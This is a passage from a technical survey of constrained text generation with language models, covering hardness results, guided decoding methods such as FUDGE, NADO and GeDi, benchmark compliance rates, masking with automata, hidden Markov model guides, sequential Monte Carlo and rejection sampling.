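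The theorem builds on *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021). A standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each next-token distribution, so it cannot represent a distribution whose next-token probabilities require more. Additional training data does not remove this limit. To remove it, the number of parameters would have to grow faster than any power of the text's length.

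Kim and colleagues apply this to a base model filtered by a yes-or-no checker. Their proof uses texts that consist of a logical formula followed by a proposed solution. For example, the formula might require both "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" and "not x₁ or not x₃". Setting the three variables to true, true and false satisfies it, while false, true and false does not. The argument runs as follows:

1. The base model can write any formula followed by any proposed values, right or wrong.
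2. The checker accepts a text if the values make the formula true. This is quick to test.
3. The target distribution therefore contains exactly those formulas that have a solution, each followed by values that solve it.
4. Suppose that an efficient token-by-token model could produce exactly these texts. To find out whether a formula has a solution, anyone could feed it to the model and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. A positive result would mean that a solution exists, and zero would mean that none does.
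5. That would be a quick way to decide whether any such formula is solvable. This problem is NP-complete, so a quick method for it would prove that P = NP.

The proof shows that the efficient model must either allow at least one violating text or exclude at least one complying text. It therefore gets wrong which texts are possible, as well as how probable they are.

A base model combined with a neural guide is itself an efficient token-by-token model, so the theorem applies to GeDi, FUDGE and NADO. When their scores are always positive and the program does not prune, they can still produce texts that violate the constraint.

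### What the theorem leaves open

A model can still guarantee compliance if it may exclude some complying texts. In the setting of the proof, an efficient model could write only formulas in which every clause contains at least one variable without a "not", and then set all variables to true, so that every text complies. The model would not match the target distribution, because it would never write solvable formulas such as "not x₁", but the definition of a guarantee does not require a match.

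Kim and colleagues tested a similarly crude method on ordinary text. They required 30-token outputs from Google's Gemma 2B to include "amazing", which happened in about 0.23% of unsteered samples. Their program let the model write 29 tokens, then forced "amazing" as the last one if it had not already appeared. Every output complied, but nearly all ended with "amazing". The KL divergence from the target distribution was 6.06, compared with 0.633 for the trained method the researchers recommend, which also guarantees the keyword.

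Some cases remain easy despite the theorem, such as required openings and base models with a small memory. For neural models, Kim and colleagues know of no exact method even for a constraint as simple as avoiding "bad". They doubt that one exists but have not proved that none does.

Pachet and Roy prove that even finding just the single most probable complying text, without matching the whole target distribution, is NP-hard in general. Their proof uses the base model described earlier, which writes random bits and stops immediately afterwards only if those bits solve a formula. If the constraint requires the text to stop at that point, producing any complying text that this model could write means solving the formula. For such a model, guaranteeing compliance can be computationally infeasible even if the output distribution is allowed to be badly distorted.

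Pachet and Roy suggest that these results explain why language models often miss a metre by one syllable or produce a near rhyme instead of a true one. The failures are consistent with the theorems, but the theorems concern worst cases, and a model could also miss a syllable because it has learned pronunciation poorly. In practice, the imperfect scores, pruning and early stopping described above explain more of a particular guide's failures.

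### How errors grow with length

A close match to the target distribution might still be good enough, but it is harder to maintain in longer texts. If steering leaves a banned word with a probability of 0.01% at every step, about 1% of 100-token texts will contain it. The share rises to 9.5% at 1,000 tokens and 63% at 10,000.

A trained guide also distorts the relative probabilities of the texts that comply. In the example above from Rohatgi and colleagues, where the guide overrates texts ending in *a* by 10%, the overlap between the steered distribution and the target distribution falls from about 81% for 100 letters to 45% for 1,000 and 2% for 10,000. NADO's error bounds indicate that consistent scores would prevent this distortion.

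In another example, a guide has no effect even though each of its scores is within a factor of two of the true value. The base model writes random 0s and 1s, and the guide is meant to make it write more 1s. The guide gives each text the true value of that text without its newest bit. As a result, 0 and 1 always get the same score as candidates for the next bit, and steering does not change the output.

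Something similar could happen with a guide that recognises an insult only after the next word has been written. By then, a program that writes strictly from left to right can no longer use the information, unlike one that can delete tokens.

### Whether backtracking helps

Rohatgi and colleagues' method with deletion is called VGB. It generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum devised in 1989 to sample solutions to mathematical problems.

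A prefix's score affects both the chance of entering that prefix and the chance of deleting its last token. A score that is too high makes both moves more likely, and in the long run the two effects cancel. The walk therefore visits each finished text in proportion to its base probability times its final score, regardless of how the guide scores unfinished texts. If an exact checker supplies the final scores, these visits follow the target distribution.

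Errors in the guide then mainly affect how long the program takes. If every score for an unfinished text is within a fixed factor of the true value, the number of moves needed grows roughly with the square of the text's length. The walk may still be at an unfinished text when time runs out, so it may need repeated attempts, which raise the total to roughly the cube of the length. A modified version brings it back to roughly the square. For guides that are accurate only on average, Rohatgi and colleagues prove the weaker result that typical complying texts do not become far rarer than they should be.

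With an exact checker, VGB also never outputs a violating text, because the checker gives such texts a weight of zero. The guarantee comes from the checker, so a program without deletion can have it too if it applies the checker to the last token and starts again whenever no option passes. If a trained guide also has to score the finished texts, violations remain. In the bracket test, which used a trained guide in this way, almost 7% of completions were wrong even with deletion.

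The same test indicates why deletion helps. On an opening where about half of the completions were correct, first mistakes were most common at the fourth, fifth, sixth and eighth of 17 positions. The guide's average score dropped quickly after such a mistake, so a program that could delete had time to repair it.

Backtracking can improve the mix of texts even when every output is correct. Rohatgi and colleagues took 12 unusual prefixes that the base model completed correctly 1% to 10% of the time, and used an exact checker for the finished strings. They measured how far the positions of the opening brackets departed from those in properly filtered samples. The average error was 0.39 without backtracking and 0.25 with it, and backtracking did better on all 12 prefixes. The faster version, which uses momentum, lost this advantage.

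VGB took about as many steps as rejection sampling, which gets the proportions exactly right. Depending on the opening, VGB averaged between 315 and 508 steps, and rejection sampling between 276 and 981. VGB took fewer steps for ten of the 12 openings, but the difference was modest at these compliance rates. Its advantage should be larger for constraints that are met less often, because the number of steps rejection sampling needs is inversely proportional to the compliance rate.

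Results on ordinary language models are more limited. When the small Qwen2.5 model wrote test cases for a Python function, deletion reduced the error in the distribution of test data lengths from 92.2 to 69.8, but made no clear difference to the types of data. Deletion led to more valid test cases when the guide used the base model's internal states averaged over the text so far, but not when it used only the state at the latest token.

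## How often steered text has complied in tests

On the CommonGen keyword test, sentences generated with NADO contained an average of 97.1% of their required keywords (coverage), but only 88.8% of the sentences contained every required keyword (success rate). Results for toxicity and sentiment depend just as much on the measure, and also on which classifier scores the text.

### Keywords

Zhang and colleagues give both figures in the GeLaTo paper. If 1,000 sentences each need four keywords and 112 of them leave out one keyword each, the success rate is 88.8%, but coverage is 97.2% because only 112 of the 4,000 keywords are missing. NADO's typical failure is therefore a sentence that lacks a single keyword.

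Human raters hardly noticed when NADO left out keywords. They scored its use of keywords at 2.71, compared with 2.73 for GeLaTo, which never omits one, and 2.47 for the unsteered model. But a program that requires every keyword would reject one in nine of NADO's sentences.

The gap between the two measures widens as the number of keywords grows. If a guide includes each keyword with a probability of 97.1%, independently of the others, it includes all of them 88.9% of the time when there are four keywords and 74.5% of the time when there are ten.

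FUDGE did much worse. In the Ctrl-G paper, Zhang and colleagues report that 47.0% of FUDGE's sentences contained all the keywords. The table compares the two guides with NeuroLogic and A\*esque, which use no trained guide and instead search many unfinished sentences for ones that are probable and meet the constraint. A\*esque also looks ahead at likely continuations.

| Method | Coverage | Success rate | Part of CommonGen |
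|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | not reported | 47.0% | test |
| NADO | 97.1% | 88.8% | development |
| NeuroLogic | 97.7% | 93.9% | test |
| A\*esque | 97.8% | 97.9% or 98.8% | test |

All four methods steered versions of GPT-2 Large already trained to write sentences from keywords. But FUDGE and NADO were tested on different sets of keywords, so the difference of 42 percentage points is only a rough comparison. Meng and colleagues measured NADO's coverage, while Zhang and colleagues reproduced the system to measure its success rate.

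Small differences in the table mean little. A\*esque's success rate is higher than its coverage, which is impossible if both were measured on the same sentences, and the GeLaTo and Ctrl-G papers report different success rates for A\*esque.

FUDGE's guide may have added nothing in this test. Meng and colleagues' base model reached 87.0% coverage without a guide when it was given the keywords. With four keywords per sentence, that coverage implies a success rate of at least 48%, above FUDGE's 47.0%. The comparison is loose because the base models and keyword sets may differ.

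Search did better than either guide here, but it relied on a base model that could already do the task. When the base model was not given the keywords, A\*esque took 473 to 614 seconds per sentence, compared with 9 to 11 seconds when it was.

### Toxicity

Most toxicity tests use RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 collection of 100,000 sentence openings from web text. Liu and colleagues took 10,000 nontoxic openings and generated 25 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. They measured, as Deng and Raffel did, the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. A continuation counted as toxic if the Perspective API scored it at least 0.5 out of 1.

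Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, later added results for FUDGE and for their own method, MuCoLa:

| System | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Average highest score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 52.0% | 0.527 | 25.5 |
| FUDGE | 37.1% | 0.437 | 13.0 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 0.363 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 0.314 | 32.4 |
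| MuCoLa | 8.8% | 0.308 | 29.9 |

GeDi more than halved the share of prompts with a toxic continuation, but its perplexity more than doubled. FUDGE cut that share by less than a third. Its continuations had very low perplexity but also used fewer different words than GPT-2's, so the low perplexity is not a sign of good writing. Kumar and colleagues note that very low perplexity often comes from repetition and a preference for common words.

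A prompt counts as toxic if any of its 25 continuations is toxic, so these figures are higher than the share of individual texts that are toxic. If every continuation carried the same risk, GPT-2's 52.0% would mean that 2.9% of its texts were toxic, compared with 1.8% for FUDGE, 1.0% for GeDi and 0.5% for DExperts. The real rates are probably higher, because a prompt counts only once however many of its continuations are toxic.

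DExperts also reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1% on a small version of GPT-3, even though OpenAI's interface revealed only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. With GPT-2, three minutes of fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments was enough for DExperts to roughly match GeDi.

### Problems with toxicity scores

Toxicity results from different papers often can't be compared directly. Unsteered GPT-2 Large produced a toxic continuation for 25.4% of prompts in the TRACE paper by Weng and colleagues, but for 52.0% in Liu and colleagues' study. The perplexities were almost identical (25.6 and 25.5), so the texts were probably similar but scored differently, possibly because the Perspective API changed between the two studies.

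Weng and colleagues nevertheless compare their own results with older figures for GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts. GeDi's 21.7% looks like a negligible improvement on the new baseline of 25.4%. TRACE's 2.6% is about a fifth of the 12.8% listed for DExperts, but Deng and Raffel obtained 2.1% for DExperts with an unsteered baseline of 25.7%. Measured the same way, TRACE and DExperts might be about equal. The table is therefore weak evidence for the TRACE paper's argument that exact calculation with a simple classifier beats a neural guide.

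The same table gives FUDGE an average highest score of 0.302, but Kumar and colleagues report 0.437. The 0.302 looks like a copying error, because FUDGE's other figures match theirs and 0.302 is the score they list for a version of DExperts.

The scores can also be wrong about individual texts. Liu and colleagues cite extensive research showing that toxicity classifiers are far from accurate, partly because they rely on spurious features, clues that happen to accompany toxicity in the training data. If a minority group's name appears mostly in insulting comments, for example, a classifier may learn to treat the name as toxic. A guide trained on similar data would then steer away from harmless text about that group, and the benchmark would count this as an improvement.

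For this reason, Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of continuations for 120 prompts. Raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and they found the two equally fluent. This difference is much smaller than the drop from 52.0% to 12.8%, but the results are compatible because most single continuations from either system are harmless, so most pairs differ little in toxicity.

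### Revising whole texts

MuCoLa works on the whole text at once instead of choosing tokens from left to right:

1. It starts with a fixed number of random tokens.
2. It computes how a small change to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, would affect the text's probability and any constraint that the text violates.
3. It changes the embeddings accordingly, adds some random noise and replaces each result with the nearest real token.
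4. It repeats the last two steps up to 250 times.

The weight on a constraint grows while the text violates it and shrinks once the text complies, so the program can go back to improving fluency.

For sentiment, Kumar and colleagues used 15 prompts and generated 20 positive continuations for each. The table shows results for continuations of 20 tokens. The sentiment classifier had learned from 15 different datasets, and a separate classifier judged grammar:

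| System | Judged positive | Judged grammatical | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 61.3% | 78.7% | 38.6 |
| FUDGE | 79.3% | 94.0% | 10.3 |
| GeDi | 99.7% | 54.0% | 268.7 |
| DExperts | 95.4% | 81.6% | 55.4 |
| MuCoLa, with two classifiers | 96.0% | 76.7% | 28.9 |

Almost all of GeDi's texts were positive, but nearly half failed the grammar check. FUDGE wrote grammatical text but missed the requested sentiment about a fifth of the time. MuCoLa and DExperts had neither problem to the same degree. However, MuCoLa is 15 to 20 times slower than ordinary generation and requires the text's length to be set in advance.

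The results again depended on which classifier scored the texts. Two other sentiment classifiers rated only 67.6% and 63.0% of FUDGE's texts as positive. For DExperts, the share rated positive ranged from 83.4% to 95.4% across the three classifiers.

Kumar and colleagues report that 99.7% of MuCoLa's outputs on CommonGen contained every keyword, but this figure may instead be coverage, the average share of the required keywords that appear in an output. For the search method NeuroLogic, the same table gives 91% and an average of 3.30 keywords per output. Each task required four or five keywords, so if 91% of outputs had contained all of them, the average would have been at least 3.64.

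Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, proposed a faster way to revise text, called DAB. The base model writes a draft, and the program uses the gradient of the constraint's score to propose a replacement token for each position. The base model then writes the text again, with a penalty on tokens whose meaning is far from the proposed ones. After several rounds, the program keeps the draft with the best score.

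They compared DAB with three related methods, MuCoLa, COLD and BOLT. For sentiment, the table gives the average probability of "positive" under the classifier that steered the text and under an outside classifier trained on Yelp reviews. The keyword task required one word related to a topic:

| Method | Positive, steering classifier | Positive, outside classifier | Keyword included | Grammar score in keyword task (0 to 1) | Perplexity in keyword task |
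|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa | 0.841 | 0.843 | 100% | 0.25 | 475 |
| COLD | 0.697 | 0.515 | 100% | 0.21 | 242 |
| BOLT | 0.903 | 0.747 | 99.1% | 0.71 | 32 |
| DAB | 0.992 | 0.894 | 99.0% | 0.73 | 23 |

The two methods that included every keyword produced mostly ungrammatical text. DAB and BOLT missed about one keyword in a hundred but produced far better text. That trade-off would suit most uses, but not a program that fails whenever a keyword is missing.

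The steering classifier rated text from DAB, BOLT and COLD 10 to 18 points more positive than the outside classifier did. A method that searches for text its own classifier scores highly also finds text that the classifier overrates, so only an outside judge gives a fair compliance rate.

DAB also had the lowest average toxicity of the methods Pynadath and Zhang tested. They report that 6.8% of its text was toxic. This is a share of all texts, so it should not be ranked against results based on the worst of 25. Their comparison did not include GeDi, FUDGE or NADO.

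### A higher score without compliance

A guide can raise its own score and still leave compliance almost unchanged. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) found this with a diffusion model in *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*. Unlike the language models in the rest of this report, a diffusion model starts with random noise in every position and gradually turns the whole sequence into text.

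The researchers used 180 constraints written as regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns. Seventy described JSON files and 110 described ordinary sentences, for example ones with a given word in a given position. The researchers trained three classifiers to predict from the unfinished state whether the final text would match, then used the classifiers' gradients to steer generation.

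Given one example that would comply and one that would not, the best classifier would rank the compliant one higher about 81% of the time. Steering raised the classifier's average score from 0.4 to 0.6, but only 2.27% of the sentences and none of the JSON files matched their patterns.

The researchers then replaced the trained classifier with a calculation. At each step, the diffusion model provides a separate probability distribution for every position in the text, and a finite automaton can be used to compute the exact probability that a text drawn from those distributions matches the regular expression. With this score, the same diffusion model complied in 92.9% of cases for sentences and 68.4% for JSON. Steering therefore worked, and the problem was the trained classifier's score. A single wrong character can break a match, so a text can resemble complying texts closely enough for the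 classifier to score it well and still violate the pattern.

This test shows that an increase in a guide's score is not evidence of compliance. It does not measure how often GeDi, FUDGE or NADO would fail, because those guides take real tokens as input instead of a noisy internal state.

### Guides and plain instructions

The original experiments mostly steered models that could not follow instructions, so a guide had little competition. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, repeated the comparison with open models of 7 billion parameters. Three crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 10 for the requested quality. Most tasks had 50 prompts, and the topic task had 20. The table shows results for Mistral 7B. The plain instruction was a single sentence, with no examples and no attempt to improve the wording:

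| Method | Non-toxic | Positive | World news | Sensationalist | Exciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 6.48 | 7.26 | 6.79 | 7.08 | 6.76 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 |
| DExperts | 7.22 | 7.39 | 7.20 | 6.91 | 6.84 |
| Plain instruction | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 |
| Human writer | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.24 | 7.44 |

In the first two columns, the figures for no control and for DExperts come from the version of Mistral without instruction training.

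The plain instruction scored highest of the automatic methods in every column. Its lead over FUDGE was clear for positive sentiment and world news but negligible for sensationalism. It also matched the human writer, who was one of the researchers. The results do not include an instruction combined with a guide, so it is unclear whether a guide could improve text that a prompted model already writes well.

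Instructions worked much less well when the model had to count. When asked, Mistral wrote between one and five words 72% of the time, but exactly five words only 12% of the time. It never wrote a text with exactly two verbs when asked to. Ashok and Póczos found that people can do these tasks almost perfectly. They did not test FUDGE or DExperts on these tasks.

Much larger models also often failed to meet constraints in 2024. For the Ctrl-G paper, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to continue stories or fill gaps in them while including given phrases, keeping to a length, or both. It complied in 55% to 59% of continuations. When filling gaps, it included the phrases 60% of the time but kept to the length only 20% of the time.

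Small models still have difficulty following rules in long conversations. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 240 conversations in which a user adds, changes and withdraws simple rules, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. The model followed 79% of the rules in force. Compliance fell from 88.7% in the first turn to 65.3% in the eighth, and only 27.5% of conversations contained no error. Asking the model to write down the current rules before each answer reduced compliance to 58.7%. In a separate set of conversations, a program that supplied the correct list of rules at every turn raised compliance from 79.9% to 87.7%.

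Varshney and Yadav did not test a guide, which might hold up better over many turns, as FUDGE did in the Japanese tutor.

Recent comparisons with prompting have had mixed results. FUDGE beat prompting in both language tutors, but in An and colleagues' politeness test only DExperts did, and GeDi did not. All these comparisons used open models. GPT-5.4 handled grammar points successfully from a prompt alone, which suggests that a stronger model can make the guide unnecessary. A guide is therefore most likely to help someone who must use a particular, less capable model and whose prompts have not worked well enough.

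### Where failures cluster

Steering fails most often when the prompt pulls the other way. Liu and colleagues sorted prompts by how GPT-2 Large normally continued them, then steered towards positive or negative text. The table gives the share of continuations with the requested sentiment:

| Requested sentiment | Kind of prompt | Unsteered | GeDi | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Neutral | 50.0% | 86.0% | 94.5% |
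| Positive | Negative | 0.0% | 26.8% | 36.4% |
| Negative | Neutral | 50.0% | 91.3% | 96.2% |
| Negative | Positive | 0.9% | 60.4% | 64.0% |

When steering towards positive text, DExperts failed on 5.5% of continuations after neutral prompts and 63.6% after negative ones. The earlier calculations predict this pattern for constraints that the base model rarely meets. An average over easy prompts is therefore weak evidence of how well the guide works when someone most needs it. Both systems also succeeded more often at turning text negative than at turning it positive.

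Conflicting requirements cause similar problems. Kumar and colleagues used MuCoLa to generate positive text containing a word that usually appears in negative text, or the reverse. It failed about 90% of the time, although it handled sentiment and keywords well separately.

There is less evidence on how length affects compliance. Most published compliance rates for guides describe very short texts, because the main toxicity tests stop at 20 tokens and CommonGen requires only a single sentence. MuCoLa's control of sentiment weakened slightly when continuations grew from 20 to 50 tokens, and many of the longer texts ended in repetition.

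## Methods that do guarantee the constraint, and what they cost

A program can guarantee a constraint by masking, which sets the probability of every token that rules out compliance to exactly zero, or by checking finished texts and discarding the failures. Masking takes almost no extra computation, but it distorts the output, and reducing that distortion takes more computation. Discarding failures from the base model causes no distortion, but each success may take hundreds of attempts.

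### Masking with a finite automaton

In an example from the Ctrl-G paper by Zhang and colleagues, a text must contain the phrase "gets cold". A finite automaton with three states can check this:

- **A:** The phrase has not started. The word "gets" leads to B.
- **B:** The last word was "gets". The word "cold" leads to C, another "gets" stays in B, and any other word leads back to A.
- **C:** The phrase has appeared. Every word stays in C.

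The automaton starts in A and accepts a text if it is in C when the text ends. After each token, the program updates the state, looks up which tokens can still lead to acceptance, and masks the others. In A and B, almost any word can still be followed by "gets cold", so the program masks only the end token. If the phrase were banned instead, the program would mask "cold" whenever the automaton was in B.

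The lookup is fast. Dang and colleagues measured 1.83 milliseconds per token with masking and 1.69 without it. OpenAI's interface and open tools such as Outlines and XGrammar offer masking. A finite automaton cannot track unlimited nesting, such as brackets inside brackets, so XGrammar uses a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves.

Masking distorts the output because the program rescales the remaining probabilities at every step. If the allowed tokens held a share α of the base model's probability, rescaling multiplies each token's probability by 1/α. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that these factors multiply over the whole text. In the earlier two-word example, complying words hold only 1% of the probability after A and 50% after B, so masking makes complying texts 100 times as probable if they start with A but only twice as probable if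 they start with B. The target distribution multiplies the probability of every complying text by the same factor, about 17. As a result, A opens 90% of the masked texts, compared with 15.3% under the target distribution.

The same paper shows that the output's KL divergence from the base model is the average sum of −log α over the steps. This is 4.21 in the two-word example, compared with 2.83 for the target distribution, which satisfies the same constraint.

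Zhang and colleagues asked two tools for a sentence ending in "in the park". The masking tool guidance wrote an unrelated fragment about something "heavily secured" and added the phrase to the end. Ctrl-G, which estimates how likely each word is to lead to the required ending, wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

Distortion can also make valid answers less accurate. In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write SQL database queries for 1,034 questions. The queries returned the right result 52.5% of the time with masking and 57.6% of the time with plain rejection sampling, which follows the target distribution exactly.

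### Masking within a token budget

Under ordinary masking, a text can also reach its length limit before it is complete. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports endless repetition under masking, more often with smaller models. A repetition penalty can help, but the paper attributes the repetition to the distorted distribution, which the penalty does not correct.

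Dang and colleagues fix the length problem by asking a stricter question: can the text still comply within the tokens that remain? Before generation, the program works backwards through the automaton:

1. At the last position, it marks the accepting states.
2. At each earlier position, it marks every state from which some token leads to a state marked one position later.
3. During generation, it allows a token only if that token leads to a marked state.

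Shorter texts count too, because the program pads them with end tokens. Suppose a text consists only of brackets, three brackets are open, and four tokens remain. Another opening bracket would leave four brackets to close with three tokens, so the program masks it. With five tokens remaining, the program would allow it.

With this *budgeted masking*, all function calls were valid in the test described earlier. Generation took 1.10 times as long as it did without any constraint, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary masking. The extra time is small for that gain, but budgeted masking does not reduce the distortion.

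### A guide whose scores a program can compute exactly

GeLaTo and Ctrl-G replace the yes-or-no marks with probabilities. Computing the exact probability that the constraint will be met is intractable for a neural model, so Zhang and colleagues compute it for a hidden Markov model that approximates the base model.

The method has three steps:

1. The base model writes many texts without any constraint, and the program fits the hidden Markov model to them.
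2. The user supplies a constraint, which the program turns into a finite automaton.
3. At each step of generation, the program multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the hidden Markov model's probability that the finished text will comply.

For the third step, Ctrl-G fills in a table before generation starts. Write B(t, z, s) for the probability of complying when t tokens exist, the hidden Markov model is in state z and the automaton is in state s. At the final position n, B(n, z, s) is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 if it is not. Earlier values follow from

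B(t, z, s) = Σ P(z′ | z) · P(x | z′) · B(t + 1, z′, s′)

where the sum runs over next hidden states z′ and tokens x, and s′ is the state that the automaton enters from s after reading x. TRACE uses the same kind of recursion with a weight for each token in place of the automaton.

Suppose a text must contain "snow". The hidden Markov model has a winter state, in which 20% of tokens are "snow", and an office state, in which 1% are, and it never switches between them. As long as the word has not appeared, the table contains these values:

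| Tokens left | Winter state | Office state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.8% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once "snow" has appeared, every value is 1. Early in the text, a word such as "icy" gets a high score because it makes the winter state more likely. If "snow" has not appeared before the last position, every other word there leads to the bottom row of the table and scores exactly zero.

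The same holds for any automaton. If a token makes compliance impossible, every continuation ends in a rejecting state, where the value is 0. The token's score is then a sum of terms that are all 0, so it is exactly 0, whereas a neural guide can only approach 0.

Errors in the hidden Markov model therefore change how often each compliant text appears, but cannot cause violations. Suppose the model estimates the satisfaction probability as 0.02 after A and 0.4 after B, when the true values are 0.01 and 0.5. Then 31% of texts would start with A instead of 15.3%, and every text would still comply. If the program replaced every positive score with 1, the method would become masking again, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

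### What GeLaTo and Ctrl-G cost

Zhang and colleagues calculate that GeLaTo's computation roughly doubles with each additional keyword. With 16 candidate sentences at a time, GeLaTo took 11.1 seconds per sentence for three keywords and 41.6 for five, compared with 5.8 and 29.3 for the fine-tuned GPT-2 alone.

GeLaTo and Ctrl-G both included every keyword in every CommonGen sentence, which neither FUDGE nor NADO achieved, and they did so without reducing the quality of the text. With base models trained on the task, GeLaTo scored 34.0 on BLEU and NADO scored 30.8. When the base model had no training with keywords, Ctrl-G scored 32.1 and GeLaTo scored 30.3. GeLaTo's text also improved as its hidden Markov model imitated GPT-2 more closely, which supports the idea that accurate forecasts help.

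Ctrl-G's computation grows in proportion to the length of the text and the number of transitions in the automaton, and with the square of the number of hidden states. To steer the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2, Zhang and colleagues fitted a large guide model to 5 million sampled texts. The guide had 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters.

They used it for the story-editing test in which GPT-4 often broke the rules. Crowdworkers who did not know the constraints rated the text from 1 to 5:

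| Task | Method | Met the constraint | Average rating | Met it and rated above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a story | Ctrl-G | 100% | 4.08 | 92% |
| Continue a story | GPT-4 | 57% | 4.40 | 56% |
| Fill a gap | Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.67 | 79% |
| Fill a gap | GPT-4 | 36% | 3.44 | 24% |

The ratings include some tests without constraints. GPT-4, which is now several generations old, wrote better continuations than Ctrl-G. Ctrl-G always met the constraints, but about a fifth of its insertions were rated 3 or lower. It also generated 128 texts for each request and kept the most probable one, which requires more computation.

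The size of the automaton can be the main obstacle. Ctrl-G needs a *deterministic* automaton, in which each token leads from a state to exactly one next state. In a nondeterministic automaton, a token can lead to several next states, which sometimes makes the automaton exponentially smaller. For the SQL grammar in their tests, Dang and colleagues built a nondeterministic token automaton with 31,858 states, but the computer ran out of memory while constructing the deterministic one. Their method works with either kind.

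### Sequential Monte Carlo

A program can also correct the distortion of masking by writing several texts side by side and shifting its effort towards the better ones. Statisticians call this *sequential Monte Carlo*, and they call each unfinished text a particle. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, combined it with masking. In its simplest form, the program repeats these steps until all the texts are finished:

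1. It adds one token to each particle, using a mask.
2. It weights each particle by the share of the base model's probability that the mask left in place at that step.
3. It draws a new set of particles from the old ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Particles with high weights get copied, and those with low weights tend to disappear.

The weights undo the factors that rescaling introduced. Suppose nine of ten particles in the two-word example start with A and one starts with B. At the second word, each A particle gets a weight of 0.01 and the B particle gets 0.5. The A particles then hold 0.09 of the total weight of 0.59, or 15.3%, which is the correct share.

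Not every set of ten contains exactly one B, though. There is a 35% chance that it contains none, and the program then has nothing to copy. The average results over many runs are as follows:

| Particles | Texts that begin with A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 42.5% |
| 100 | 16.5% |
| Target distribution | 15.3% |

With enough particles, the output comes as close to the target distribution as the user likes. But Parys and colleagues object that the method has no principled stopping rule, so a user cannot easily tell how many particles are enough.

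Dang and colleagues reduce the number of particles by choosing better tokens. They combine budgeted masking with a hidden Markov model, as Ctrl-G does, and use the weights to correct the hidden Markov model's errors. If the hidden Markov model's estimates were exact for the two-word example, a single particle would already begin with A 15.3% of the time.

The table gives results for their 1,000 function calls, written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A call counts as correct if it names the right function with the right arguments:

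| Method | Valid, 16 particles | Correct, 1 particle | Correct, 16 particles | Time per token, relative to no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 95.4% | 66.4% | 69.7% | 1.08 |
| Budgeted masking with 1,024 hidden states | 100% | 65.4% | 71.5% | 3.11 |
| Budgeted masking with 16,384 hidden states | 100% | 66.5% | 71.6% | 10.2 |

The larger hidden Markov model takes more than three times as long as the smaller one and adds only 0.1 percentage points with 16 particles, so the smaller one is the better choice here. The user also has to generate 16 texts for each answer. Sampling and fitting took between two and five hours on one GPU, and this only has to be done once for the base model.

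More than a quarter of the calls guaranteed to be valid were still wrong. Validity was 4.6 points higher than with ordinary masking, but accuracy was only 1.9 points higher, so most of the newly valid calls probably contained a wrong function or argument. An automaton can require a city's name to appear in quotation marks, but it cannot check that the name is the one the user meant.

With one particle, there was nothing to correct the hidden Markov model, and fewer SQL queries returned the right result than with ordinary masking (56.2% against 59.8%). With eight particles, the hidden Markov model did better than ordinary masking (69.1% against 67.2%).

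Sequential Monte Carlo can also use checks that are too slow for a mask, which must test tens of thousands of candidate tokens at every step. Loula and colleagues run slow checks, such as executing a partly written program, only on the particles. This let small open models outperform models more than eight times their size on data-science code, SQL, goal inference and molecule design.

### A trained guide on top of a mask

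A trained guide can correct the distortion a mask causes without weakening the mask's guarantee. *The Parser Already Knows* introduces such a guide, called SHIM, for grammars. The base model writes 1,000 texts without constraints, and a program labels each one as following the grammar or not. Like FUDGE and NADO, the guide learns to predict this label at every token.

SHIM uses the candidate token and information that the masking program already tracks, such as which brackets are open, instead of reading the whole prefix. It can therefore be very simple, and one version is a logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for each feature. The program multiplies the masked probabilities by the guide's scores, so forbidden tokens, which have probability zero after masking, remain at zero.

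On 14 grammars for short logical formulas, with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral as the base model, the logistic regression reduced the average KL divergence between the output and target distributions from 0.165 to 0.038. Generating a text took 2.52 seconds, compared with 2.97 with masking alone, probably because better early choices led to shorter texts. Sequences of SQL commands were harder. SHIM helped with most of the four queries tested, but plain masking stayed closer to the target on the only query that combined two tables.

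SHIM has the same limits as the mask below it, including the possibility of running out of tokens. It must also be trained for each new grammar, although fitting takes at most five minutes. Ctrl-G doesn't need that training, but *The Parser Already Knows* points out that it cannot directly handle context-free grammars.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling needs only a checker, not an automaton, and causes no distortion. As *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes, the expected number of attempts is one divided by the satisfaction probability. In the two-word example, that is 1/0.059, or about 17 attempts.

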